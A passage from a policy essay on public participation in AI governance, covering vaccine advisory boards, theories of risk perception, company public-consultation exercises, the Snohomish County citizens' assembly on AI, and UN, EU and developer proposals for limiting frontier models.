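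The effect on vaccination is harder to measure. HealthDay's *Fewer Newborns Are Getting The Hepatitis B Shot At Birth* (2026) describes a study of 1.3 million babies, which found that the share of American newborns who got the hepatitis B vaccine within a day of birth fell from about 80% in 2020–22 to 65.6% in June 2026. But the decline began in mid-2023, more than two years before the committee's December vote, according to *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (2026) by Masters, the study's lead author. She links the decline to vaccine hesitancy.

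The timing does fit for babies whose mothers were known to be infected. Their vaccination rate held at 97–98% through 2025, then fell to 93.9% in the first half of 2026. The committee had not changed its advice for those babies, so confusion or lost trust might explain the drop, but six months of data isn't enough to establish that.

Staggered terms would have slowed all this down if the law had also protected members from dismissal. If 17 members served four-year terms and about four seats came up each year, a new minister would need more than two years to appoint a majority. But a minister with good reasons to reform a complacent board would have to wait just as long. The American rulings on removal also make it doubtful that Congress could protect members from dismissal if their board issued binding decisions.

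The qualifications for board members also need to be set out somewhere the minister can't change them. Kennedy's department has since broadened the membership criteria in the charter that Murphy relied on (Pkhakadze (2026), in *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope*). This could make future appointees harder to challenge. Finally, the law could specify what happens when a board can't meet. For vaccines, it could keep existing recommendations in place and send new products to a named substitute.

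### Does public fear distort priorities?

Stephen Breyer argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court, that American regulators spend far too much on small risks. He described a circle in which alarming news frightens the public, Congress responds with strict and detailed laws, and agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions that make the risks look larger.

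His best-known example is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, the soil was already safe enough for a child to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year, and no children played there because the site was a swamp. Burning the remaining soil would have raised the figure to 245 days at a cost of $9.3 million, and one company went to court over that cost.

Breyer's remedy was a small group of elite civil servants, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, who would compare risks across government and move money to where it would save the most lives. The obvious objection is that this group would have great power and little contact with the people whose safety it was trading off.

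The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied more of the psychology in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). People judge a danger as likely if examples come easily to mind, and they copy each other's alarm. When a bad outcome is vivid enough, they also pay little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical answers were:

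| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In one experiment, people would pay less than 50% more to avoid an electric shock when the risk was 99 times as large. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the public to set a risk tolerance for AI. An assembly that has just heard a vivid account of an engineered pandemic might give the same answer whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

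Sunstein wants regulators to compare costs and benefits before acting, as a check on public fear. He and others point to an estimate by Tammy Tengs and John Graham that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money differently. Lisa Heinzerling, another legal scholar, replied that many of the costliest rules in comparisons like this never took effect. The waste was therefore probably smaller than estimated, though her criticism doesn't show that the priorities were right.

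The psychologist Paul Slovic's "Perception of Risk" (1987) is the main defence of lay judgement. In studies by Slovic and his colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk and put nuclear power first, while a small group of experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. The lay groups could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but they also rated a hazard as riskier if it inspired dread, could kill many people at once, was new or poorly understood, was outside people's control, or harmed some people for the benefit of others.

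Slovic thinks many of these are legitimate concerns that experts leave out. A thousand deaths among mountaineers who chose the danger are not morally the same as a thousand deaths among people who live beside a factory and never agreed to the risk. Even counting deaths involves a choice. Over two decades, in Slovic's example, American coal mining became safer per ton of coal but more dangerous per miner, so whether there was progress depends on the measure. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* (2004) similarly argues, about GM crops, that experts alone should not decide which questions to ask and which comparisons to make.

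Sunstein accepts that consent and fairness should count, but he doubts that Slovic's surveys reveal a considered alternative to the experts' view, because quick, intuitive answers would produce the same pattern. Rankings alone cannot settle this, since people might rank nuclear power as very risky out of concern about consent, a false belief about radiation, or both.

Frontier AI is a hard case for both Slovic and Breyer. It has nearly all the traits Slovic lists, since it is new, poorly understood, potentially catastrophic and outside most people's control. Breyer's method ranks risks by death toll, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. An elected body that closely followed polls on jobs and misinformation might also neglect rarer, larger dangers.

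### Which bodies are exposed

| Failure | Open consultation | Elected control | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake participation | Highly exposed | Exposed through letters to politicians | Mostly avoids it |
| Self-selected participation | Highly exposed | Exposed through lobbying and low turnout | Shares a milder form |
| Political capture | Exposed through the choice of question | Highly exposed | Members are hard to replace, but organisers are not |
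| Misdirected priorities | Exposed | Exposed | Shares it, with more time to correct mistakes |

Forged opinion reaches elected politicians too. The New York investigators found that the broadband campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. An assembly's organisers meet its members in person, so nobody can invent them, but campaigners could still flood it with written submissions. Assemblies also have a self-selection problem because most people refuse the invitation, and quotas only partly correct for that.

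The easiest way for a minister to capture an assembly would be to change who briefs it, much as Kennedy removed the medical societies from ACIP's working groups. Letting each side choose some of the witnesses, as the Korean organisers let each side write its own chapter, would make this harder, but it would also give a fringe view as much time as a well-supported one unless someone independent checked the claims.

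Assemblies have an advantage in setting priorities because their organisers can separate mistaken fears from disagreements about values. They could ask members to rank several AI risks, show them the best available estimates of likelihood and harm, and then ask them to rank the risks again. If a risk drops down the list, the fear probably rested on a factual mistake. If members still rank it highly and can explain why, for instance because the people in danger never agreed to it, the board should treat that as a judgement about values. The test would be less reliable for catastrophic AI risks, because estimates of those risks vary widely and members might reasonably ignore them.

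## What has happened when the public was consulted about AI?

AI companies have asked the public for its views since 2022, and one of them interviewed more than 80,000 people in a single week. In 2026 an American county held a citizens' assembly on its own use of AI. The organisers gave participants very little power.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose such a scale, inspired partly by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. When a body such as a developer or a regulator can decide alone, the scale measures how much of the decision that body has handed to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

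| Level | What the public process does | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the company chooses to ask | Participants make recommendations and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | Participants write the rules, and the company can change them only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
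| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company applies the rules as written, if that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under stated conditions, and binds | A plan to deploy a new model can trigger the process |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Democratic bodies control when to reopen the rules |

South Korea's reactor panel was at roughly L3, because President Moon had promised to accept its answer. Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", which sounded like L2, but the government then adopted and diluted them as it saw fit, which is L1.

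The levels measure only power, so Ovadya and colleagues add a checklist for quality, which includes whether participants resemble the population and whether the authority can legally bind itself. They warn that giving binding power to a poor process is risky. If the feedback forms from Britain's "GM Nation?" had been binding, fewer than one adult in a thousand would have decided for everyone else.

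The scale has two weaknesses. First, it treats the power to start a process as a step beyond the power to bind, although a body can have the first without the second. Ostbelgien's permanent council convenes assemblies itself, but the parliament can refuse their recommendations, so the council has part of L4 without reaching L3. Second, the scale ignores how much the decision matters. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside members that rules on individual social media posts, at L4 for those rulings but only L1 for its broader policy advice. They add that Meta didn't design the board to be representative. A developer could reach L4 on its chatbot's tone of voice while keeping the decision to train a dangerous model entirely to itself.

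### The first company experiments

In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups for Meta's first Community Forum, which discussed bullying and harassment on the company's virtual reality platform. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, helped run it. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to consider questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

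These details come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Landemore, the theorist who defends the wisdom of large groups. She describes the forums as one-off pilots, names no decision that they changed, and wants Meta to make them a standing institution. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta's AI laboratory, put the forums at L1. According to Rose, a former Meta employee, the programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI.

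*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) documents OpenAI's first exercise better. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, recruited 1,000 Americans whose mix of age, sex, income and region matched the country's. Participants read the start of a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. They saw two possible endings at a time, chose the one they preferred and could add their own. Software ranked the endings by how often each won.

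The voting pool held 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. The top five all came from participants. If the two groups of statements had been equally popular, that would have happened by chance about 0.3% of the time, so the organisers had missed something that people cared about. The top statement expressed a worry about relying too heavily on technology that people don't understand. A statement calling for sufficient regulation came second, and one calling for no regulation came last.

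The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. The method may partly explain this result, because a vague statement that hardly anyone would vote against can rank above a precise one without mattering more to anyone. One of the top five statements, for example, was "That it is used to help (not hurt) people". Misuse ranked highest among the specific risks. Fears about advanced AI, including systems "taking over", ranked sixth of the 15 categories, ahead of social and economic harms such as lost jobs.

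OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the findings and respond. Six participants spoke to the company at a roundtable. Its published reply is two paragraphs long. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, listed work it was already doing, and promised to support research in line with the recommendations. It didn't accept or refuse any of the six recommendations individually, and it set no dates, so the arrangement was much weaker than a reply duty.

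The moderators also removed some statements before anyone could vote on them. Most were duplicates, nonsense or abuse, but the moderators also excluded statements they could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. The aim was to choose which risks to test for, and no test could satisfy that person. But the exercise therefore can't show how many other participants shared this opinion about whether to build AI.

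Later in 2023 the same non-profit worked with Anthropic on a public constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and judged each other's. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's outputs were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own list. She takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and is weak evidence of how the public would handle a decision such as whether to release a model.

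Anthropic later used one clause from the public's list to train a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues therefore place the exercise between L0 and L1. They point out that it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had committed in advance to rules for editing the principles and grounds for rejecting them. That would have cost little money, but Anthropic would have lost the freedom to ignore awkward results.

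OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded ten teams to build prototype methods for consulting the public. The company chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Ovadya and colleagues defend running such experiments inside companies because developers know the technical context and can act faster than legislators, and because a process that works in industry could move into government later. But a company can end a consultation it chose to start, just as NICE ended its Citizens Council.

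### Surveys, interviews and a new constitution

OpenAI returned to the subject in 2025 with a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. This is still L1, because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

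In December 2025 Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages, using a tool built on its model, Claude. The interviews covered what users wanted from AI, whether AI had delivered it and what scared them, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the study as probably the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted.

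The interviews can show what worries people who use Claude, in far more detail than a tick-box survey. But they left out people who avoid AI because they distrust it, and interviewing more users would not fix that. Participants also spoke to a machine instead of to each other, so nobody had to answer an opponent's argument or look for a compromise.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, two months before the results of the interviews. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, without asking Claude's tens of millions of users. That puts the document at L0, more than two years after the company had shown that a public alternative was possible. A coherent document is harder to write by vote than a list of short principles. That may be a good reason for staff to write the first draft, but not for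 keeping the public from reviewing it.

Anthropic's own polling suggests that Americans would not be content with this. Only 15% said they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and on most questions answers differed little by party, region or education.

### Can a model summarise the public fairly?

Anthropic had Claude classify the answers from 80,508 interviews because nobody could read them all quickly. Landemore favours using models to consult the whole world, but she warns that they are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society. They also tended to show a narrower range of moral views than people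 around the world hold.

This is a good reason for suspicion, but the evidence is indirect. *The Economist* measured the models' own apparent values, and a model that leans one way can still summarise comments accurately. To test the summaries, researchers could give a model a set of comments whose makeup they know, say 700 in favour of a policy and 300 against for a variety of reasons, and check whether the summary keeps the proportions and the reasons. They could also ask the people who wrote the comments whether the summary reflects their views.

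Something like the second test has been done. Ovadya and colleagues cite several studies in which models helped people find common ground, including one by Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind. Small groups of British participants gave their opinions on political questions, and a model drafted a statement for each group. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not. However, unlike people whose answers go into a summary of 80,000 interviews, each participant could criticise the draft before the model revised it.

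Even an unbiased summary can omit views that many people hold. If 8% of those interviewed, more than 6,400 people, thought that companies should stop building stronger models, a summary of only the five most common themes could easily leave that view out. An assembly relying on such a summary should be able to search the original answers, with names removed.

Checking the classification takes less work than repeating it. Human readers or a rival company's model could classify a random sample of 1,000 interviews, which is enough to estimate how often they disagree with Claude to within about three percentage points. A rival model might make the same mistakes as Claude, so at least some of the readers should be people, and from more than one country. Anthropic's developers should not be the only ones choosing the readers, since the interviews are partly about Anthropic's own product.

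### Snohomish County

Snohomish County, Washington, has over 870,000 residents. In 2025 reporters used public records to show that local officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. County councillors then backed a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, ran it with money from five foundations. Civic Genius's director knew of no earlier citizens' assembly on AI, although Americans have taken part in other consultations about it, such as the Common Ground Panels in Utah that Rose mentions.

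The organisers posted 15,000 letters to residents, delivered about 250 more through social services to reach people without a permanent address, and drew a representative group of 40. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a discussion of the assembly, says that all 40 deliberated. But Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that only 32 people came on the first day and 29 finished. Losing more than a quarter of the members could have made the group less representative. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is below the state's minimum wage, though the organisers also provided childcare.

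Over three weekends in May and June 2026, members heard from technology specialists, law professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account. No county employees spoke, because the county's executive kept staff away "to protect the independence of the process". Several members complained that they were writing rules for people they couldn't question. A right to summon staff, like the one Germany's nuclear waste body has over the institutions it watches, would have let members get information from staff without letting officials run the meeting.

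Members also learned that the county already used several AI tools, including licence plate readers and a system that suggests questions for emergency call operators to ask. One asked why the members were there if the county was already using these tools. They could still change the rules, but it is harder to argue against a tool once staff depend on it.

One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit finds to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought 5% would be better. The residents had trouble defining an acceptable failure rate, which an oversight assembly would also have to do. A 15% error rate might be tolerable in software that sorts emails but terrible in the tool that prompts emergency operators. Members dealt with this better in a recommendation that passed, which asks the county to audit each system as often as its risk requires.

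In an anonymous vote, 35 of more than 50 recommendations won the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when AI had helped answer an email, and residents to have legal recourse if the county leaked their data. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

A recommendation that AI should help employees and not replace a whole department or type of job received 79% support, which fell short of the required supermajority. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the number needed. The final report still listed the recommendation as having "broad support".

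The assembly also proposed a standing "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each AI system by risk and plan the audits. This would give the county standing lay members, which NICE lost when it let its Citizens Council lapse. The board's weakness is that county employees would help plan audits of tools their colleagues had chosen.

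Some members wanted to spend more time on the environmental effects of the data centres that run AI, but facilitators kept steering them back to the assembly's assigned question. Jessica Rhodes, who works at a primary school, and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to add them as an appendix. Rhodes called the facilitators dismissive. The director of Civic Genius replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls.

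### The county's response

The council had made no binding promise. HeraldNet's January editorial, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, said that after public hearings the council was expected to announce which proposals it would implement and explain its choices. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reported that Jared Mead, one of the councillors behind the assembly, thought the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

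In July the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). New America's notice for its event on 2 November, with Mead among the speakers, mentions the 35 approved recommendations but no law based on them. Four months isn't long for a council that has to hold hearings first, and the French convention's influence took years to become clear. But if the council never publishes its reasons, assembly members will have no easy way to tell whether it is acting slowly on their recommendations or has rejected them.

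The assembly was therefore L1, the same level as the highest-rated company exercises, even though its members studied the subject for far longer. Ovadya and colleagues assigned the levels for Meta's forums and Anthropic's public constitution, and the other levels in this table are based on their definitions.

| Exercise | Who took part | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–24 | About 6,500 people, then over 1,000 twice | L1 | Input to company policy, and a wider consortium |
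| Risk ranking for OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | L1 | A general reply |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | L0 to L1 | One clause in a released model's training |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams | L0 | Prototypes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people | L1 | Some changes to the text |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 users | L1 at most | Published findings |
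| Anthropic's new constitution, 2026 | Staff, the model and a few experts | L0 | The company's own text |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | 29 residents | L1 | 35 recommendations to the council |

### Limits on training and release

None of these exercises set a limit on the training or release of frontier AI. Most were about how a chatbot should behave or how a county should use software it buys. Whether to build stronger models came up only when participants raised it, and the organisers had no place for it in the process. One Snohomish member, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and came to accept that this was not an option. Learning about uses such as translation may have persuaded her, but the assembly had no power to stop a developer anyway.

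The closest thing to a limit came on 24 June 2026, less than three weeks after the assembly's final vote, when the county's elected councillors halted applications to build or expand data centres outside the county's cities. Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* covers any data centre with a planned electrical load of two megawatts or more, a tiny load compared with that of the sites where developers train frontier models. The council gave land, energy, water and noise as its reasons and didn't mention the assembly.

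The council declared an emergency so that the ordinance could take effect the same day, with a public hearing to follow within 60 days. It wanted to stop companies from filing applications under the old rules while it wrote new ones. The Cambridge and Korean moratoriums also provided a pause while decisions were made, which the public did not have when OpenAI released Astra. The halt will expire after six months, on 24 December, unless the council renews it after another hearing.

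The ordinance shows that an elected body can act quickly on AI when it already has the legal power, in this case over land. But the ordinance restricts where companies put their computers and doesn't limit what they train on them, so a developer that can't build in Snohomish County can build elsewhere and release the same model to the county's residents.

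## How do existing AI institutions and proposals divide authority?

Few public bodies have as much authority over frontier AI models as Snohomish County's council has over land, and a proposal can sound democratic while leaving the decision to the companies. To see who holds authority, it helps to ask who sets the limit, who measures whether a model stays within it, who can act if it doesn't, and who answers to the public for the result.

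### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with one resolution, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy.

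Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly then voted to appoint the 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says all their terms end on 11 February 2029. Governments could therefore replace the whole panel at once, which staggered terms would have made harder.

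The UN panel has no authority over anyone. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allow it one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs on particular themes. The United States still objected to the panel. Its delegate said that it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and called the selection opaque, Inquirer Plus reported.

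The panel also doesn't test models. It assesses existing research, so it depends on what developers and evaluators have published. In its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, the panel warned that it may be too late to act once the evidence on AI is clear. An annual report can't solve that problem when a company can go from warning to release in about a month, as OpenAI did with Astra.

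The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, finds little common ground in the statements that governments submitted, apart from the recurring theme of universal access to AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights.

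More than 1,500 written submissions showed another division. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government may have good reasons for its ranking, especially if few of its citizens can use AI yet. But a forum that hears everyone and then leaves the conclusions to governments could easily lose the other groups' priorities.

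The Dialogue also has a narrow remit. Guterres noted that it is about civilian AI, although the same models and chips have reached the battlefield, as Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments to introduce safeguards without waiting for a global framework. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a few days later she called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible".

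Stokel-Walker also describes a separate UN commission on expanding access to AI. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but no representatives of civil society or universities.

### Should governments approve the science?

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments much more say over its conclusions. Scientists write the full reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that the full report doesn't support. Because governments have agreed to every sentence, it is hard for them to dispute the findings afterwards.

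Governments can use the same procedure to remove what they dislike. In 2014 they removed charts from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income, a sensitive matter in negotiations over who should cut emissions the most. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read, and several of the scientists complained in the journal *Science*. The process is also slow, with roughly six or seven years between the IPCC's main assessments.

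The AI panel issues its reports without line-by-line approval by governments. Governments agreed on so little in Geneva that requiring them to approve every sentence would probably make an annual report impossible. But no government has committed itself to the findings, so any of them can praise the report without acting on it.

An oversight assembly could get some of the IPCC's benefit without having governments edit the experts' summary. The expert board would publish its findings unaltered, and the assembly would have to state publicly which ones it accepts and why it doubts the rest. Legislators with little scientific training might reject sound findings, but they would have to do so under their own names.

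### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over frontier AI models. The Commission can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models through its AI Office. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over the developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

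Four other bodies surround the Commission:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advise the Commission, which must inform it before acting on an alert |
| Advisory Forum | 174 members from companies, civil society and research | Give opinions when the Commission or the Board asks |
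| European Parliament | 720 elected members | Question the Commission, and block changes to some technical rules |

The panel's most original power is to send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's stricter category for systemic risk. The panel has to give the facts and its reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

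This is a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, except that scientists pull it instead of voters or interest groups. It suits dangers that the public can't see, such as a model's skill in biology. But under the Act, the Commission "may" respond, and it doesn't have to explain publicly why it has ignored an alert. The panel also has to go through the Commission to get information from a developer. If the Commission were reluctant to confront a company, it could refuse the request and leave the panel without the evidence for an alert. A duty to publish the Commission's answer to each alert, with dangerous details removed, would be a small burden. The main objection is that news of an alert could damage a company whose model turned out to be safe.

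Legislators set one of the limits themselves. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this number. However, Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, each have at least three months to object before the change takes effect, which is a good defence against relabelling.

Neither Parliament nor the Council has set a risk tolerance, though. The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, and those developers state in their own frameworks how much risk they consider acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those statements.

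Parliament has no vote on individual models, and its strongest power, dismissing the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority, is far too drastic for a dispute over one. Parliament had similarly little power over GM maize, but the Commission at least had to ask national governments first. Member states have a weaker role in AI because the Commission only has to inform the Board. This makes deadlock less likely but gives voters fewer ways to influence the decision.

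### Three proposals from American developers

The United States has no comparable federal law, and leaders of its largest AI companies have proposed ways to fill the gap. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, is a blueprint for federal legislation. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development, and in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

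| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who measures | Who can act | Who answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers, in their own frameworks | A federal testing centre and assessors it certifies | Developers decide on release | Officials answer for the testing, but not for the release |
| Amodei's outline | The government, in deciding what is too risky | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could block risky training | The officials who hold that power |
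| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers, by agreement | Undecided, with one yardstick suggested | Developers | Nobody directly |

OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Its blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and would have to explain how it had responded. If the blueprint had been law in September, OpenAI would still have decided when to release Astra.

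The blueprint would also set a deadline for each CAISI evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose developers submit 24 models a year and a CAISI team needs six weeks to evaluate each one. Three teams could evaluate 26 models a year, but two could evaluate only 17, so developers could release about seven without a finished evaluation. Congress could cause this by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting on AI safety.

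OpenAI's reason for a deadline is sound, since an overloaded agency shouldn't be able to hold up useful products indefinitely. CAISI could have a deadline for ordinary models, but any model that may have crossed its developer's highest threshold would stay unreleased until CAISI finished its review. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for a well-funded CAISI.

Other parts of the blueprint would improve on the current arrangements. Certified assessors would regularly examine how developers use powerful models internally, which a check before public release would miss. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. But Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53. A single national rule is simpler, and OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws. But if Congress later weakened the rule, the states could no longer make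 up for it with their own laws.

CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. The agency would then answer to the president, although *Slaughter* doesn't appear to require this for an agency that only tests and advises.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei argued that these developers can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Somebody has to estimate that lead, probably from intelligence reports and private company data that the public can't check. The rule would also allow the least caution when the race is closest.

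Amodei's November outline went much further than OpenAI's blueprint. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. South Korea suspended work on its reactors for about 90 days while a citizens' panel deliberated, so the wait could leave just enough time for an assembly. Amodei proposed it as a safety measure, though, and opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei wrote the rules for frontier developers, which weakens that objection, although strict rules do cost small companies relatively more than large ones.

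Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers could pass each agreed limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The yardstick they mentioned came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would presumably forbid scores below a certain number.

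Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could game the measure simply by having a model spread its probabilities more evenly. Halving the probability of each correct word from 1/2 to 1/4 doubles the perplexity, though the model may still rank the right word first every time.

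Kaplan's objections are convincing, but he works for a competitor, and a crude public measure may be better than none. The two companies are arguing over which measure is right, while no public body has said what to measure. An assembly would want limits on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, more than a limit on general skill at prediction. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to standardise, which is presumably part of perplexity's appeal.

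### What Congress could pass

Only a law could make these ideas binding on an unwilling developer. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode of a podcast that favours strong AI rules, that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if all the Democrats agreed. Overriding a presidential veto would take all the Democrats plus 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

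Wiblin thinks a strong AI law would probably fail at that point. He expects wide support for narrower measures, including better protection of model weights against theft, and possibly for protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report incidents to Congress. The last two would help with oversight by giving elected members information that companies now keep private. Neither would settle how much risk is acceptable or stop a model's release.

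### The Citizens' Track

Several proposals would have citizens set the limits. The least demanding comes from the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The assembly began as a plan for a permanent institution that would focus first on climate (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*).

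In July the campaign published a white paper and recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027. By September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

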